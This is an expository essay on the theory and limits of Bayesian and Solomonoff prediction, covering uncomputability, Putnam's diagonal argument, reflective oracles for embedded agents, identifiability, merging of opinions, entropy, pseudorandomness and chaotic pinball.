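Suppose one program runs the 215-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, and prints a 1 if that machine halts. The program contributes to M(1) only if ZFC is inconsistent. An agent able to look up M(1) to any accuracy could find out whether ZFC is consistent. It would run all programs in parallel and add up the weights of those that had printed a 1. Eventually the sum would fall short of M(1) by less than this program's weight. If the program had not printed a 1 by then, it never would, because its weight would push the sum above M(1). The same method answers every halting question, including those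 that PA and ZFC leave open.

The difference from a logical inductor is clearest for the distant digits of π. Suppose the box prints the 10ⁿth decimal digit of π on day n, encoded in bits. A logical inductor's probability that the next digit is a 7 stays near 1/10 as long as no efficient method predicts these digits. But a short program generates all of them, and Solomonoff's prior doesn't depend on how long that program takes to run, so an agent with this prior makes only a limited number of wrong guesses and then predicts each new digit with near certainty.

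### How far from computable

*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how far several versions of the prior are from being computable. A program can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever a program p finishes printing x. No coherent probability over the sentences of arithmetic can be approximated this way, but M can because M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). This happens because some programs print x and then nothing more.

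To make predictions, an agent has to divide M(x1) by M(x). Estimates of both rise as the calculation continues, so their ratio can move in either direction, and the result is only limit-computable. Neth points out that an agent whose probabilities don't add up is open to a Dutch book. One remedy is to normalise the prior, which means scaling up the probabilities of 0 and 1 after each printout until they add up to 1. This preserves dominance and so the error bound. A different remedy is to leave out programs that print only a finite string, but the result is much harder to compute:

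| Version of the prior | Probability of a printout | Probability of the next bits, given a printout |
|---|---|---|
| M | Approachable from below | Limit-computable, but not approachable from below or above |
| M, normalised | Limit-computable, but not approachable from below or above | The same |
| Only programs that print forever | Not limit-computable | Not limit-computable |

Leike and Hutter prove the negative results in the last row for specially chosen universal machines. The last version is the hardest to compute because deciding whether a program prints forever means answering an endless series of halting questions, one for each further bit. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal must be at least limit-computable to be useful, since an ordinary computer cannot even approach anything harder. M and its normalised form are both limit-computable.

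### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, a year before Solomonoff published his theory, Hilary Putnam used a diagonal argument against Carnap's inductive logic. The argument shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, so none can fully replace Solomonoff's prior. For any computable prior, the sealed box can contain a program that computes it. Each second, the box runs this program on the bits printed so far and prints whichever next bit is less likely under the prior, or 0 if both are equally likely.

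The prior never gives the bit that appears a probability above 1/2, so it gives the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ and the endless sequence a probability of 0. It does no better than a coin on a sequence that is deterministic and computable. (If the program supplies only approximate probabilities, the box can still choose a bit whose probability is not much above 1/2.)

This box prints the same sequence whether or not an agent is watching, whereas the contrarian device reads the agent's forecast. A different predictor can learn the sequence, and Solomonoff's prior M learns it quickly if the program inside the box is short. Leike and Hutter use this construction to show that M is not computable. If M were computable, the box could run it, and M would give the first n bits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But the sequence would then be computable too, so by dominance M would have to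 give those bits at least some fixed positive probability for every n.

Neth reports that the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg examined in 2019 whether Solomonoff's theory answers Putnam's argument, and concluded that the argument stands. M succeeds on every computable sequence only because no agent can compute its predictions.

Defenders usually reply that the prior is a standard to approximate. Neth argues that this conflicts with their reply about the choice of machine, which relies on convergence, because usable approximations are not guaranteed to converge. By Putnam's argument, each computable approximation gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that, in this case, one of the two must give positive probability to the event that shared evidence drives them towards maximal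 disagreement.

One possible reply is that an agent can hold the uncomputable prior as its real opinion and use the approximation only to report it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an opinion that nothing in it can compute. Another reply is to allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences, but then the agent assumes in advance that those sequences will not occur. How serious this problem is depends on which sequences an approximation has to rule out.

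### Powerful predictors are complicated

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) studies what computable predictors can achieve with unlimited time and data. His predictors guess one bit at a time, and a predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making errors. Putnam's construction gives, for every predictor, a computable sequence on which all its guesses are wrong. The program for that sequence is the predictor plus a fixed number of instructions for reversing its guesses, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.

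A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would have a complexity below n. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always guesses 0 learns any sequence of a million random bits followed by endless 0s.

Predictors this powerful exist. One has h written into it, where h is the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. It runs all these programs until h of them have printed past the end of the data, then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the data so far. Its length is about n bits plus a small multiple of log n. But no program can calculate h for every n, because a single predictor could then learn all computable sequences, which is impossible.

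Legg also shows that beyond some level n, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. Given a set of axioms that proves only true statements about predictors, a short program could search all proofs for one that some predictor is this powerful, and print the first such predictor it found. The program needs a fixed number of bits for the axioms and instructions, and only about log₂ n more to specify n. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of a predictor whose complexity has to be about n. For large n this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists. Legg estimates that for reasonable axioms and machines the limit is around n = 1,000.

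These results depend on sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg proves that one simple predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the n-th bit within 2ⁿ steps for all sufficiently large n. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs every program of length up to n for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and predicts the next bit from the first program whose output matches the bits so far. Putnam's construction still produces a sequence that this predictor fails to learn, but that sequence takes more than 2ⁿ steps to compute.

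No physical box could print such a sequence for long at one bit per second. Approximations that rule out only such sequences would therefore agree on every sequence a bounded agent is likely to meet, which makes Neth's dilemma less pressing in practice. Legg's predictor is still impractical, because after 50 bits it would have to carry out about 5 × 10³⁰ steps, which would take 160,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

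### Agents outside their own hypotheses

Solomonoff's prior covers processes that programs can generate, but no program can generate an agent that predicts with this prior. This doesn't matter while the agent only watches the box from outside. If its actions influence the data, or if its surroundings contain a second agent of the same kind, the true process may not be in the mixture, and the error bound no longer applies. The standard model of an agent that acts on its surroundings is Hutter's AIXI, which extends the Solomonoff prior to surroundings that respond to actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

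An agent's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to how the other agents actually behave. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the difficulty of ensuring this with two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each expects the other to cooperate until some unknown round, or until its opponent defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same type, so both priors contain a grain of truth. But if the players also consider it possible that the other copies its opponent's last move, the best response is a strategy that neither prior includes.

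The paper solves the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about machines that may consult the same device. A question names a machine T, an input and a number p. The rules for the answer are:

- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers 1.
- If T outputs 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, the oracle answers 0.
- In all other cases it may give either answer, or choose at random.

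Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. Any fixed answer would be wrong, as with the contrarian device. The oracle instead returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, so T outputs each with probability exactly 1/2, which permits either answer.

Leike and colleagues prove that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. It cannot decide which programs halt, because its random answers hide that information. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* then forms a mixture over all surroundings that machines with access to the oracle can generate, and shows that the completed mixture belongs to this class and dominates everything in it. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a machine with the oracle can carry out the best policy under such a mixture, so each agent's prior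 gives positive probability to surroundings that contain other agents of equal power.

Even with a grain of truth, an agent may never learn to act well in unfamiliar surroundings, because it may avoid an action that wrongly looks disastrous under its prior. Leike and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. If all the agents do this, their behaviour converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by changing only its own strategy.

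A simpler idea is to keep the ordinary prior and treat the agent's actions as more data to predict. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call this joint AIXI and analyse it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They consider surroundings that show the agent the bit it has just chosen. For some sequences of choices, the predictor never settles into near-certainty about the next observation, even though that observation only copies the agent's choice. Such a sequence must be uncomputable, but AIXI's own choices can be uncomputable too.

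With a normalised prior, the predictor does learn these surroundings, and any others that are deterministic and computable, whatever the agent does. Together, the two results imply that the original predictor's missing probability goes to the possibility that no further bit will come, rather than to the wrong bit. Wyeth and Hutter stress that an adversary chooses the actions in their proof, and that nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

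More recent work combines self-prediction with reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own policy. In November 2025 Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, extended this approach to several agents. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent that holds it, so the agent has to learn about its own behaviour as well as its surroundings. They prove two main results about agents of this kind:

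- If their priors contain a grain of truth, their behaviour converges to approximate "subjective embedded equilibria", in which each agent does nearly the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others.
- With the help of a reflective oracle, one can construct a prior that contains a grain of truth and also covers all computable universes.

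Under a prior that favours short descriptions, an agent's own choices are evidence about what other agents will choose. A universe in which two agents run the same program takes fewer bits to describe than one in which they run different ones, so the agent expects others to resemble it. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, the agent can reason that the copy will make the same choice, and therefore cooperate. According to classical game theory, the agent should defect, because its choice has no causal influence on the copy. Philosophers still disagree about which reasoning is right.

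Reflective oracles let an agent be one of its own hypotheses, but they do not make it bounded. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the main limitation of the approach, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat repeated improvements to itself.

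## Hidden parameters that only data can reveal

An agent with Solomonoff's prior takes account of what every program prints, but it still does not know which program the sealed box runs, and a cleverer prior would not change that. Suppose two worlds differ only in the seed, which is 3 in one and 7 in the other. Before the agent observes anything, it is in the same state in both worlds, so it gives "the seed is 3" the same probability in both. A probability of 0.9 would be nearly right in the first world and badly wrong in the second.

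The seed is a hidden parameter, a fixed fact about the environment that affects observations but that the agent does not know in advance. If the agent knows the program, its probabilities for the sixteen possible seeds add up to 1. Each seed is the true one in one of sixteen possible worlds, so the probability the agent gives to the true seed averages 1/16 across those worlds, whatever its prior. Changing the prior to raise that probability in one world lowers it in at least one other.

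An agent can start out with true beliefs about its surroundings if someone made the observation before it existed. For example, a robot's builder may have looked inside the box, seen a 3, and written it into the robot's prior. If the box had held a 7, the builder would have written a 7, so the robot's initial state differs between the two worlds. An agent can also be right by luck, but it would be just as confident if it were wrong.

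### A lock with twenty switches

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each up or down, and opens at only one of the 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 settings. If the agent considers all the settings roughly equally likely, its guess has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

A prior that favours simplicity gives more probability to settings that short programs can print, such as "all up" or "up, down, up, down". The agent might give "all up" a probability of one in a thousand. This helps if the owner was lazy, but the agent assigns the same probability whether the owner was lazy or not. Few settings can benefit in this way. There are only 2,047 strings of at most 10 bits, so at most 2,047 settings, or about 0.2%, have descriptions that short. If the owner tossed a coin for each switch, the setting is probably not one of them.

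Twenty reliable yes-or-no answers are enough to find the setting, one for each switch. Nineteen are not, because they can form only 524,288 different patterns. The agent can name one setting for each pattern, so it will be right for at most half the settings. (If it can only try settings and see whether the lock opens, it will need about 524,000 tries on average.)

Now suppose each answer is wrong 10% of the time. To measure what an answer is worth, let the surprise of an event with probability p be log₂(1/p) bits. Before asking about a switch, the agent expects 1 bit of surprise from learning its true position. After an answer it gives the reported position 0.9 and the other 0.1, so it expects

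0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits.

The answer removed 0.53 bits of uncertainty. A theorem in Claude Shannon's theory of communication implies that no yes-or-no question with this error rate can remove more on average. The agent starts with 20 bits of uncertainty about the whole lock, so it needs at least about 38 answers on average (20/0.531) to become practically certain of the setting.

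Simple methods need many more questions. If the agent asks about each switch three times and takes the majority answer, it uses 60 questions and gets the whole setting right only about 57% of the time. Asking about each switch five times takes 100 questions and raises the success rate to about 84%.

### What it costs to learn a number

The chance that the radioactive box prints a 1 could be any number between 0 and 1, and no finite printout reveals all its digits. We can still measure how much worse the agent predicts because it doesn't know this chance. The agent's loss on each bit is the surprise of that bit under the agent's own probabilities. Its extra loss is its total loss minus the total loss of a predictor that uses the true chance from the start.

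The dominance argument for Solomonoff's prior works for any list of hypotheses. It limits the extra loss to log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. For the lock, with equal weight on each hypothesis, the limit is 20 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that needless hypotheses raise this limit because they take weight from the others. Doubling a list of equally likely hypotheses raises the limit by one bit.

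This bound is useless for the chance of a click, since a prior spread smoothly over all numbers gives each exact value probability 0. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that one can use the weight of a small neighbourhood around the true value instead, and that a term of order log n then appears in the bound for n observations. For one unknown number, the extra loss is about

½ log₂(n) bits,

or 5 bits after 1,000 observations and 10 bits after a million. The rule comes from Jorma Rissanen's work on data compression in the 1980s and from a 1990 paper by Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron.

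The factor of one half comes from the rate at which averages become precise. After n bits, the proportion of 1s is typically within about 1/√n of the true chance of a 1, so an agent can distinguish roughly √n values of that chance. Specifying one of √n values takes log₂(√n) bits, which equals ½ log₂(n). The agent can distinguish about 32 values after a thousand observations and about 1,000 after a million.

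The rule leaves out a constant that Clarke and Barron's full formula includes. Suppose the true chance of a 1 is 0.7 and the agent starts with a uniform prior. After seeing k 1s in n bits, it assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being a 1. The full formula gives an expected total extra loss of about 4.1 bits after 1,000 observations and 9.0 after a million. Around the thousandth observation, each new one adds only about 0.0007 bits.

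The rule holds under these conditions:

- Given the parameter, the observations are independent and all follow the same law.
- Different values of the parameter lead to different probabilities for the data.
- These probabilities vary smoothly with the parameter, and even a small change in it affects them.
- The true value lies inside the permitted range, not at its edge.
- The prior has a continuous, positive density around the true value.

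If a box prints only 1s, the true chance of a 1 is 1, the top of its range. A uniform prior gives n 1s in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), so the extra loss is log₂(n + 1). After 1,000 observations, this is about 10 bits, twice what the rule predicts.

Learning d unknown numbers from n observations takes about (d/2) log₂(n) extra bits. A loaded die has five unknown numbers, since its six chances must add up to 1, so learning them takes about 25 extra bits over 1,000 rolls. Rissanen also proved that no method can do substantially better, except on a set of parameter values whose size shrinks towards zero as n grows. Solomonoff's prior does better when the chance is a computable number, because its total error is then bounded, but the computable numbers have total length zero.

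### Facts that the data cannot settle

More data helps only if the parameter makes a difference to the data. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives the standard definition. Let P_θ be the probability distribution of an observation when the parameter has the value θ. The parameter is identifiable if

θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′.

Suppose the box contains a switch that is connected to nothing. Any given printout has the same probability whether the switch is up or down, so by Bayes' theorem each new bit multiplies the odds between the two positions by 1. An agent that starts with odds of 3 to 1 that the switch is up will still have those odds after a trillion bits. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot, 2013) describes someone who hears only the results of coin tosses. This person can find out whether the coin is biased towards heads or tails, but not whether it is a nickel, a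 dime or a quarter.

A parameter can also affect the data without being identifiable. Suppose the source emits a particle in any given second with chance a, and the detector registers it with chance b. The box then prints a 1 with chance ab. If the agent learns from a long printout that ab is 0.3, a could be 0.5 and b 0.6, or a could be 0.3 and b 1. The agent can rule out values below 0.3 for either parameter, since neither can exceed 1, but its relative odds for any two pairs with the product 0.3 have not changed. More of the same data would not change them either, but the agent could run a different experiment, such as testing the detector with a source of known strength.

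Some parameters are unidentifiable only because their names can be swapped. If a box prints numbers scattered around two unknown centres, swapping the names "first centre" and "second centre" leaves the predictions unchanged. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) deals with this by putting the components in a fixed order, much as we could always call the lower centre the first. A naming convention would not separate the source from the detector, because they are different physical facts.

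An agent can predict the bits well without knowing these facts. If ab is 0.3, the right probability for a 1 is 0.3, whatever the two factors are. Two agents with opposite opinions about the disconnected switch can make identical predictions forever. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that, from a purely practical point of view, only predictions matter, not the models behind them. That seems right as long as the set-up stays the same. But if somebody installs a detector that catches 90%, the chance of a 1 becomes 0.45 under the first explanation and 0.27 under the second, and the agent cannot work out which to expect from the old printout, however long it is.

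### When data lead to the truth

In 1949 Joseph Doob proved that if a parameter θ is identifiable and the observations are independent given θ, a Bayesian agent's probability almost surely concentrates around the true value, for every true value in a set with prior probability 1. Miller explains that an endless run of observations reveals the distribution P_θ through the proportions of the outcomes, and P_θ determines θ because θ is identifiable. As the agent observes more, its estimates converge to the ones it would have if it saw the entire run.

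The theorem does not cover the remaining values, which have prior probability 0 but may be numerous. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives an extreme case, in which an agent who starts out certain that the parameter is 0 can never learn that it is anything else. *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) adds that the theorem does not identify the exceptions, so one cannot use it to check a particular value. Miller accepts this criticism but replies that a well-chosen prior makes the exceptions negligible. If there are finitely many unknown numbers and the prior density is positive everywhere, the exceptions form a set of volume zero.

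Belot reports David Freedman's 1963 result that, when observations are independent and have finitely many possible outcomes, the agent converges to the true chances if and only if its prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of them, however small. This condition is no longer enough if the box can print any whole number. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances of all these numbers, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first, yet leads the agent to the second when the first is true. Other priors always lead the agent to the true chances, even in this setting.

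### Merging of opinions

Agents with different priors may still come to agree. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known theorem on this in 1962. Let P and Q be two agents' probabilities for everything the box might ever print, and suppose Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, meaning that every event with probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. Then, with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between the agents' probabilities for any future event shrinks to zero as they watch the same printout. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that if the condition also holds in the other direction, both agents are certain that they will agree.

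Suppose one agent gives each of the sixteen seeds a probability of 1/16, and another gives seed 3 a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest among the other fifteen. Their opinions will merge whatever the seed is. If the second agent instead gives seed 7 a probability of 0, the second agent is still certain that the first will come to agree with it, but the first agent is not certain of this because it thinks the seed might be 7.

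*Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for this kind of merging. This is a strict requirement. Suppose one agent knows that the chance of a 1 is exactly 0.7, and the other starts with a uniform prior over all chances. However much data they share, the first gives probability 1 to the claim that the proportion of 1s will approach exactly 0.7, and the second gives it probability 0. Their probabilities for the next bit still converge, which the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer called weak merging.

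Neither kind of merging guarantees that the agents are right. Two agents that are both certain the chance is 0.5 agree from the start, even if the true chance is 0.7. Merging also cannot settle what the data cannot reveal, so agents can agree on every future bit and still disagree forever about the disconnected switch.

"With probability 1" also does not specify which printouts produce convergence. Recent work answers this for computable probabilities using algorithmic randomness. In this theory, a statistical test is a program that lists smaller and smaller sets of printouts, where the n-th set has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A printout fails the test if it belongs to all the sets. For a fair coin, the endless printout 010101… fails the test whose n-th set contains every printout that shares its first n bits. A printout that passes every such test is Martin-Löf random. Schnorr randomness is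 a weaker standard that uses only tests whose sets have computable probabilities.

Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2024), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, studied agents that estimate an unknown quantity from a growing body of data. For several classes of quantities, they showed that the estimates converge to the truth on exactly the data that are random in one of these senses. They also worked out when a computable rate of convergence exists, which would let an agent calculate how much data it needs for a given accuracy.

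*Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) characterises randomness through predictions of the next bit. Suppose an agent has a computable prior ν that gives every finite printout a positive probability, and let μ be another such prior. Before each bit, the agent can calculate the extra loss it expects from predicting with μ instead of ν. The prior μ counts as close to ν if the expected total extra loss, calculated with ν as the truth, is finite. The printout is Martin-Löf random relative to ν exactly if, for every μ close to ν, the extra losses the agent calculates along that printout have a finite sum. A similar theorem holds for Schnorr randomness if the expected total extra loss must also be computable.

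By this standard, the uniform prior is not close to certainty that the chance is 0.7, because its extra loss grows like ½ log₂(n). Huttegger and colleagues see merging as a partial answer to the complaint that Bayesian conclusions depend on an arbitrary prior, but they acknowledge that the agents must already share some basic assumptions about how the data arise.

### Belot's objection

The theorems of Doob and of Blackwell and Dubins guarantee success with probability 1 under an agent's own prior. Belot regards this as a fault in Bayesianism, because it forces agents to be certain of success even at problems where they can see many ways to fail.

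His examples concern the whole endless printout. Suppose the agent must judge whether the box will eventually print only 0s. It gives half its prior to fair coin tosses and spreads the other half over all the printouts that end in endless 0s. Anyone who knows this prior can write a printout that makes the agent change its mind forever. The printout has 0s until the agent thinks it more likely than not that only 0s will follow, then irregular bits until the agent thinks the opposite, then 0s again, and so on. An agent can avoid this only if some finite printout would settle its opinion for good, and it would then be wrong about some of the ways the printout could continue. Every prior therefore fails on infinitely many printouts, yet the agent must assign probability 0 to its own failure.

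Belot adds that failure is "typical", in a topological sense, for an agent that can always be made to change its mind by finite data. The definition uses a game in which two players take turns adding blocks of bits to a printout. A property is typical if the second player can always ensure that the finished printout has it. The second player can defeat this agent by adding, on every turn, a block that makes the agent change its mind twice.

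Topological typicality is a poor measure of how likely failure is. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that, for a fair coin, the sequences in which the proportion of 1s approaches one half have probability 1 but are topologically atypical, because any finite sequence can be extended with a block of 1s long enough to push the proportion away from one half. This doesn't make a fair coin unlikely to come up heads about half the time. Belot uses the topological measure because it doesn't depend on anyone's prior, but his main complaint, that the agent cannot assign any positive probability to failure, doesn't require that measure.

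Some Bayesians accept this and point out that probability 0 does not mean impossible. The philosopher Adam Elga instead proposed dropping the requirement that probabilities add up over infinitely many exclusive cases, which allows an agent to doubt that it will converge on the truth. The doubt may be justified, since *Deceptive Credences* (2020) describes agents without the usual guarantees whose probabilities approach certainty in a false hypothesis.

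The complaint is most convincing for forecasting, where it affects every prior. Each second, the agent announces its probability that the next bit is a 1. It is calibrated if, in the long run, its average forecast matches the proportion of 1s, both when it announces 0.5 or more and when it announces less. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that every Bayesian is certain of being calibrated. But an agent with a computable prior is not calibrated on the Putnam box built for that prior. The agent can know this, but it must still assign probability 0 to the box's infinite printout.

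The objection is weak when applied to the seed, the lock or the chance of a click. Belot himself counts finding a coin's bias among the easy problems. In these problems, an agent that rules out no range of values converges on the true value, whatever it is.

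## Random events that no prior can predict

Even an agent that knows the exact chance of a click cannot predict the next bit from the radioactive box. We can calculate the loss that remains for such an agent, and it is far greater than the extra loss from having to learn the chance.

### The loss that remains when the chances are known

Suppose a bent coin lands heads with chance p, and the agent gives heads probability q. Its loss on a flip is again its surprise, which is log₂(1/q) bits for heads and log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits for tails. The expected loss is therefore

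p log₂(1/q) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − q)).

Since log₂(1/q) = log₂(1/p) + log₂(p/q), and likewise for tails, this is the sum of two quantities:

- H = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))
- D = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

H is the entropy, the average surprise that remains for a predictor that knows the true chance. H does not depend on q, so no choice of prior can reduce it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra average surprise from using q instead of p. It is 0 if q = p and is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x. Applying this inequality to q/p and (1 − q)/(1 − p) gives −D ln 2 ≤ (q − p) + (p − q) = 0. *Theory as data compression* (2026) states the same split for data of any kind.

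If p = 0.7, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737, or about 0.881 bits per flip. Over 1,000 flips, different agents can expect these losses:

| Probability the agent gives to heads | Entropy (bits) | Extra loss (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 from the start | 881 | 0 | 881 |
| Learned from the flips | 881 | roughly 5 | roughly 886 |
| Always 0.5 | 881 | 119 | 1,000 |
| Always 0.9 | 881 | 222 | 1,103 |

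The figure of 5 bits comes from the half-log-n rule. As the flips go on, learning adds a negligible number of bits per flip, but the thousandth flip still has the same 0.881 bits of entropy as the first.

Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that entropy also limits data compression. Any code from which a reader can recover the flips needs at least H bits per flip on average, so someone who knows the bias exactly must still receive about 881 bits to learn how 1,000 flips came out. A code built on the wrong probabilities needs D extra bits per flip, which *Universal Coding on Infinite Alphabets* (2008) calls its redundancy.

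An agent that knows a coin's chance of heads is 0.7 has probabilistic omniscience about the coin, meaning that it knows the true chances. But its chance of calling all 1,000 flips correctly is at most 0.7¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵⁵. For any sequence of flips, there is a prior that gives it probability 1, but every prior has an expected log loss of at least 881 bits over the 1,000 flips.

### Sequences with no shorter description

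Entropy describes a source, not a particular printout. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out, a fair coin is as likely to produce a long run of 1s as any irregular string of the same length, although only the irregular string looks random. Algorithmic randomness captures the difference through K(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. A string of n bits counts as random, with a margin of c bits, if

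K(x) > n − c.

Most strings pass this test. Fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program at least c bits shorter than itself, so fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 20 bits. An endless sequence is Martin-Löf random if, for some fixed c, none of its beginnings can be shortened by c or more bits. This definition is equivalent to the one based on statistical tests, and it implies that no program can print the sequence.

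Even Solomonoff's predictor M can gain almost nothing on a random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, give an equivalent definition by Leonid Levin. A sequence is random relative to a computable source μ if there is a constant c such that, for every beginning x of the sequence,

M(x) ≤ c × μ(x).

For a fair coin, μ(x) is 2⁻ⁿ, so M's total loss on the first n bits is at least n − log₂ c. If c is 1,000, M's total loss is never more than 10 bits below that of an agent that always predicts 0.5. For the bent coin, M's advantage over an agent that always predicts 0.7 is likewise limited to a fixed number of bits.

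M's predictions converge to the true chances with probability 1, but they need not do so on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik construct a version of M and a random sequence of fair coin tosses on which its predictions never converge to 0.5. M's total loss on this sequence stays within a fixed number of bits of the loss from always predicting 0.5, so the gains from its deviations toward the actual outcomes must roughly offset the losses from its deviations away from them. Hutter and Muchnik leave open whether some other version of M converges on every random sequence.

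An agent usually cannot prove that a printout is random either. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that for any suitable set of axioms there is a number L such that the axioms cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. Finzi and colleagues report that L is often no more than a few thousand. An agent can search a million bits and find no pattern, but even if it knew every consequence of its axioms, it could not rule out that a program of, say, 10,000 bits prints the whole string.

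### Output that only looks random

John von Neumann joked that anyone who tries to produce random digits by arithmetic is "in a state of sin". Pseudorandom generators do this. Their output is not algorithmically random once it is much longer than the program and seed that produce it, but the generators are still useful. The one in JAX, a numerical computing library, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key.

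Suppose the sealed box uses a generator with a 128-bit seed to print a million bits. By the same bound as for the lock, a logically omniscient agent that knows the program but not the seed expects to lose at most 128 bits in total.

A bounded agent without the seed fares much worse. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that a generator passes every efficient test of randomness exactly when no efficient method predicts its next bit noticeably better than guessing. Finzi and colleagues measure the resulting ignorance by "time-bounded entropy", the expected loss of the best model that runs within a time limit (where "best" means the smallest sum of the model's length and its expected loss). They prove that for n bits of output this entropy is greater than

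n − 2 − nε,

where ε is the negligible advantage that an efficient test can gain. Expected losses over a million bits are therefore roughly as follows:

| Contents of the box | Logically omniscient agent | Bounded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Generator, seed known | 0 | 0 |
| Generator, 128-bit seed unknown | At most 128 | Almost 1,000,000 |
| Radioactive source with chance 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

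(The theorem assumes that pseudorandom generators exist. It concerns what happens as seeds get longer, so the figure for the bounded agent illustrates it and does not follow from it for 128 bits in particular.)

If the bounded agent has the pseudorandom generator's seed, it can predict the output as well as the omniscient agent does, because the generator runs quickly. The radioactive source has no seed, and unlimited computing power does not help predict its decays.

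### Pinball and the growth of small errors

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes chaos as a property of deterministic models in which the smallest change at the start can alter later behaviour. Heninger (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, calculates how quickly this happens in an idealised game of pinball.

Three round disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. A ball moves among them at constant speed on a flat, frictionless board. Consider two launches in exactly the same direction, separated by a tiny sideways distance d:

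1. The two paths meet the first disk at slightly different points. Seen from the centre of the disk, these points are at least an angle of d/R apart (in radians).
2. A ball leaves the disk at the same angle at which it arrives, so the bounce doubles the difference, and the paths now diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R.
3. The next disk is at least L away. By the time they reach it, the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

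Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one path could hit the middle of a disk that the other misses. Setting the ball's starting position more precisely would not help much, since Heisenberg's uncertainty principle would then make its velocity less certain.

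Better measurement buys very little. An error of d grows to the size of a disk's radius after about

log(R/d) / log 5

bounces. Measuring the start to a tenth of a millimetre gives a little over 3 bounces. Measuring it a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, gives just under 12. In general, because errors in a chaotic system grow exponentially, the period for which an agent can predict the system grows only with the logarithm of its precision.

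Each extra bounce the agent wants to predict requires another log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information about the starting position. Learning a 128-bit seed gives an agent the whole printout of a pseudorandom generator, but for an ideal chaotic system, no finite number of digits is enough to predict its whole future.

### Does chaos limit what an agent can achieve?

Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a machine with unlimited computing power could not predict most of the long-run behaviour of a chaotic system if it had to obey the laws of physics. They respond to Laplace's argument for his demon by pointing out that approximate data do not allow approximate predictions for long, even if exact data would allow exact predictions. Weather simulations, for example, become less accurate than historical averages after about 10 days.

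An agent can know a lot about a system, such as its averages, even when it can't predict the details. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable. An agent can learn how often it rains in April, much as it can learn a coin's bias. But they add that in some systems the statistics change unpredictably over time, and in others the statistics depend on how the system started.

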